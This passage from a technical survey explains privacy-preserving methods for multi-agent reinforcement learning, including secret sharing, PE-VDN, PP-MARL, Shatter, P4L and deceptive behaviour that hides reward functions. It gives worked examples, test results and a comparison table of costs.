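Each agent adds up the pieces it holds and announces the subtotal. The subtotals add up to 112, which is 12 on the dial, so everyone learns that the average is 4. Agent 2 learns nothing about agent 1's reward from the 85 it received from agent 1, since every reward was equally likely to produce that piece.

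The total can still reveal information about individual rewards. Agent 1 can work out the sum of the other two rewards, as it can when a server returns only the average. If agents 2 and 3 share their rewards with each other, they can work out agent 1's exactly, and in a team of two, each agent can always work out the other's. If agent 3 leaves and the others repeat the calculation with unchanged rewards, the total falls from 12 to 9, which reveals that agent 3's reward was 3.

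Adding a little noise helps with this, and secret sharing reduces the amount each agent must add. In the earlier example, 100 agents each needed noise with a standard deviation of 20. If outsiders see only the total, each agent can add noise with a standard deviation of just 2 before splitting its number, because the noise in the total then has a standard deviation of 20. The error in the average has a standard deviation of 0.2, the same as with a trusted server, provided every agent adds its noise.

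### Training VDN without pooling data

VDN is well suited to secret sharing because its agents' updates depend on each other only through a sum. Its usual implementation still pools everyone's observations and actions. Gohari, Hale and Topcu (2023), in *Privacy-Engineered Value Decomposition Networks for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, removed that pooling. In their method, PE-VDN, each agent keeps its own data and network, and for each remembered step computes one number:

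$$m_i = \gamma \max_{a'} \tilde Q_i(h_i',a') - \tilde Q_i(h_i,a_i).$$

In the earlier VDN example, the three robots valued their moves at 2, 3 and 1, and their best next moves at 2.5, 3 and 2. Each robot multiplies its next value by $\gamma = 0.9$ and subtracts its current value, which gives 0.25, −0.3 and 0.8. The robots round these numbers to a fixed number of decimal places and use secret sharing to find their sum, 0.75. Adding the team reward of 1 gives 1.75, the same error that a controller would compute. Each robot then multiplies this error by a gradient that depends only on its own data and network.

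A third layer of protection covers the trained networks, which may reveal something about their training data. Each agent limits the size of its gradients and adds noise to them. The usual privacy calculation for this technique assumes a fixed dataset, so Gohari and colleagues adapted it to a replay buffer, where a record affects training only until newer data replace it.

In tests on a StarCraft map with three units on each side, PE-VDN without the gradient noise won about as often as ordinary VDN and more often than independent learners. With noise at $\epsilon = 2.9$, the best version saved during training reached 80% of VDN's win rate, but the win rate of the network still in training fluctuated a lot. Results from one small map are also weak evidence of how the method would perform on harder tasks.

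The researchers don't report traffic, but it can be calculated from the protocol. For each remembered step, $N$ agents send $2N(N-1)$ numbers, which is 12 for three agents and 19,800 for 100. If a server collected the plain numbers and returned the sum, 100 agents would need only 200 transmissions. The agents also have to communicate privately with each other, so if they were connected in a line, they would have to encrypt the pieces that pass through other agents.

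PE-VDN assumes that every agent knows the team reward. If the rewards were private, each agent could add its own reward to $m_i$ before splitting $m_i$, because only the total matters.

### A centre that receives only value estimates

Yuan, Chung and Fu (2022), in *PP-MARL*, kept the controller but gave it less data. Each agent stores its observations, actions and rewards itself and has a local critic that produces a single number, $q$. The controller's network combines these numbers into a team value. During training:

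1. The controller tells the agents which remembered steps to use.
2. Each agent sends its $q$ for those steps.
3. The controller computes the reward that its estimates imply for each agent, and sends it back.
4. Each agent compares this with its true reward and returns the error, which the controller uses to improve the critics.

The agents can also add noise to $q$ or use *homomorphic encryption*, which lets the controller calculate with numbers it can't read. Neural networks normally contain steps that this encryption can't handle. In the interactive version, the agents or a trusted device decrypt the intermediate results, carry out those steps and re-encrypt the output. A linear version leaves those steps out.

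In the main test, three drones had to cover three places. The score was the number of places covered, added up over ten time steps. The privacy measure was an attacker's error in inferring the private data from what the agents shared, so a higher value means better privacy.

| Method | Attacker's error | Score | Traffic (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent learning | 0.23 | 5.5 | 0 |
| MADDPG | 0 | 6.9 | 0.34 |
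| FedQ, a networked method | 0.056 | 7.0 | 0.32 |
| PP-MARL | 0.064 | 9.4 | 0.03 |
| PP-MARL with noise | 0.20 | 8.3 | 0.03 |
| PP-MARL with interactive encryption | 0.23 | 9.4 | 1.03 |
| PP-MARL with linear encryption | 0.23 | 8.8 | 0.03 |

Independent learners share nothing, so 0.23 is the error of an attacker with no information. Without encryption, PP-MARL is much closer to full exposure than to this level of protection, so keeping raw data local isn't enough. Encryption restores full protection by this measure. The interactive version doesn't lower the score, but it needs 34 times the traffic and about 20 times the training energy. The linear version seems a good trade-off, but its traffic is the same as without encryption, which is odd because encrypted numbers usually take up more space.

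The errors in the last step may also leak rewards. If the controller estimates a reward of 5 and the agent returns a squared error of 4, the true reward must be 3 or 7. Averaging the errors over many steps would hide the individual rewards, but the controller needs the error from each step to train its network in the usual way. Yuan and colleagues list only the $q$ values as shared data, so their privacy measure may miss this leak.

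With PE-VDN and PP-MARL, agents can coordinate their training closely without sharing their observations or actions. They can also hide their rewards, but the designer has to check every number the agents return. In the drone test, the controller with encryption also protected data better than the networked method, in which neighbours share rewards and network weights.

### Splitting and encrypting models

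Networks of peers can also protect private data without adding noise. *Noiseless Privacy-Preserving Decentralized Learning* (Biswas, Even and colleagues, 2024) presents Shatter, in which each participant runs several virtual nodes. The participant splits its model into pieces and sends each piece through a different virtual node. The links between virtual nodes change at random in every round, so a receiver gets pieces without knowing whose they are. Every piece reaches some receiver, so no part of the model is lost.

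When participants share only part of a model, privacy depends on how they choose that part. In a test with 100 participants, attackers who received a random eighth of a model's parameters couldn't recognise the training images, but those who received the eighth that had changed most could reconstruct some of them. When each participant in Shatter used 16 virtual nodes, three standard attacks became infeasible and the models learned faster than with ordinary sharing, though traffic increased somewhat. Biswas and colleagues assume that participants have verified identities and don't collude.

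Shatter might protect the linear critics of 2018 less well, because a single parameter can reveal an agent's temporal-difference error if the receiver knows the parameter's old value and can guess the sender. In a team of three, the sender must be one of only two agents.

*P4L* (Arapakis, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2023) uses encryption for phones that meet by chance and have no internet connection. One phone encrypts its model parameters so that only it can decrypt them, and passes them to a second phone. The second adds its own parameters without being able to read the first phone's, and passes the result to a third. The last phone returns the total to the first, which decrypts it and sends the average to the others. With our three rewards, the encrypted running totals would be 9, 9 and 12, and the first phone would decrypt only the 12.

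The group must have at least three members. If the first phone intercepted the message between the second and third, it could decrypt that too and subtract its own number to find the second's, so that link needs separate protection. On real phones, the method used less than 3 milliampere-hours of charge, a tiny fraction of a typical battery's capacity. It needs only short-range links, so it may suit robots better than Shatter.

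None of this hides an agent's preferences from someone who watches what it does. In *Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs through Deception*, Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) studied agents that act as randomly as they can while earning a set minimum reward. They proved that an observer who knows such an agent's policy exactly can recover rewards that rank all policies in the correct order, unless the agent acts completely at random. Their alternative is to mislead observers by sometimes behaving as if other goals were valuable. Forest rangers could use this to keep poachers from learning where the animals are. This deception worked better than earlier methods in tests with single agents, but in a team it could also confuse the other agents.

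| Defence | Observer | Data hidden | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy messages (DPMAC) | Teammates | Single steps of an agent's experience, up to $\epsilon$ | Little return in most tests; most of the benefit of messages in one |
| False positions, with less dependent policies | Teammates and eavesdroppers | An agent's route, up to $\epsilon$ | Success of 0.92 instead of 0.99 |
| Noise before averaging (Muffliato) | Other agents, especially distant ones | Each agent's value, up to $\epsilon$ | A less accurate average; on expander graphs, the error is close to that of a trusted server that adds noise |
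| Secret sharing | Other agents, unless all of them collude | Each number, but not the total | $2N(N-1)$ numbers sent per sum |
| PE-VDN | Other agents, and anyone who studies the trained networks | Observations and actions | A fifth of the win rate at $\epsilon = 2.9$, plus secret sharing |
| PP-MARL, interactive encryption | The controller | Observations, actions and $q$ values | 34 times the traffic of plain PP-MARL |
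| PP-MARL, linear encryption | The controller | Observations, actions and $q$ values | 6% of the score |
| Virtual nodes (Shatter) | Participants that don't collude | Whole models and who sent them | Some extra traffic |
| Encrypted totals (P4L) | Peers that don't collude | Each model, but not the average | Encryption, with little battery use |
| Misleading behaviour | Anyone who watches | The agent's preferences | Return, down to a minimum that the user sets |
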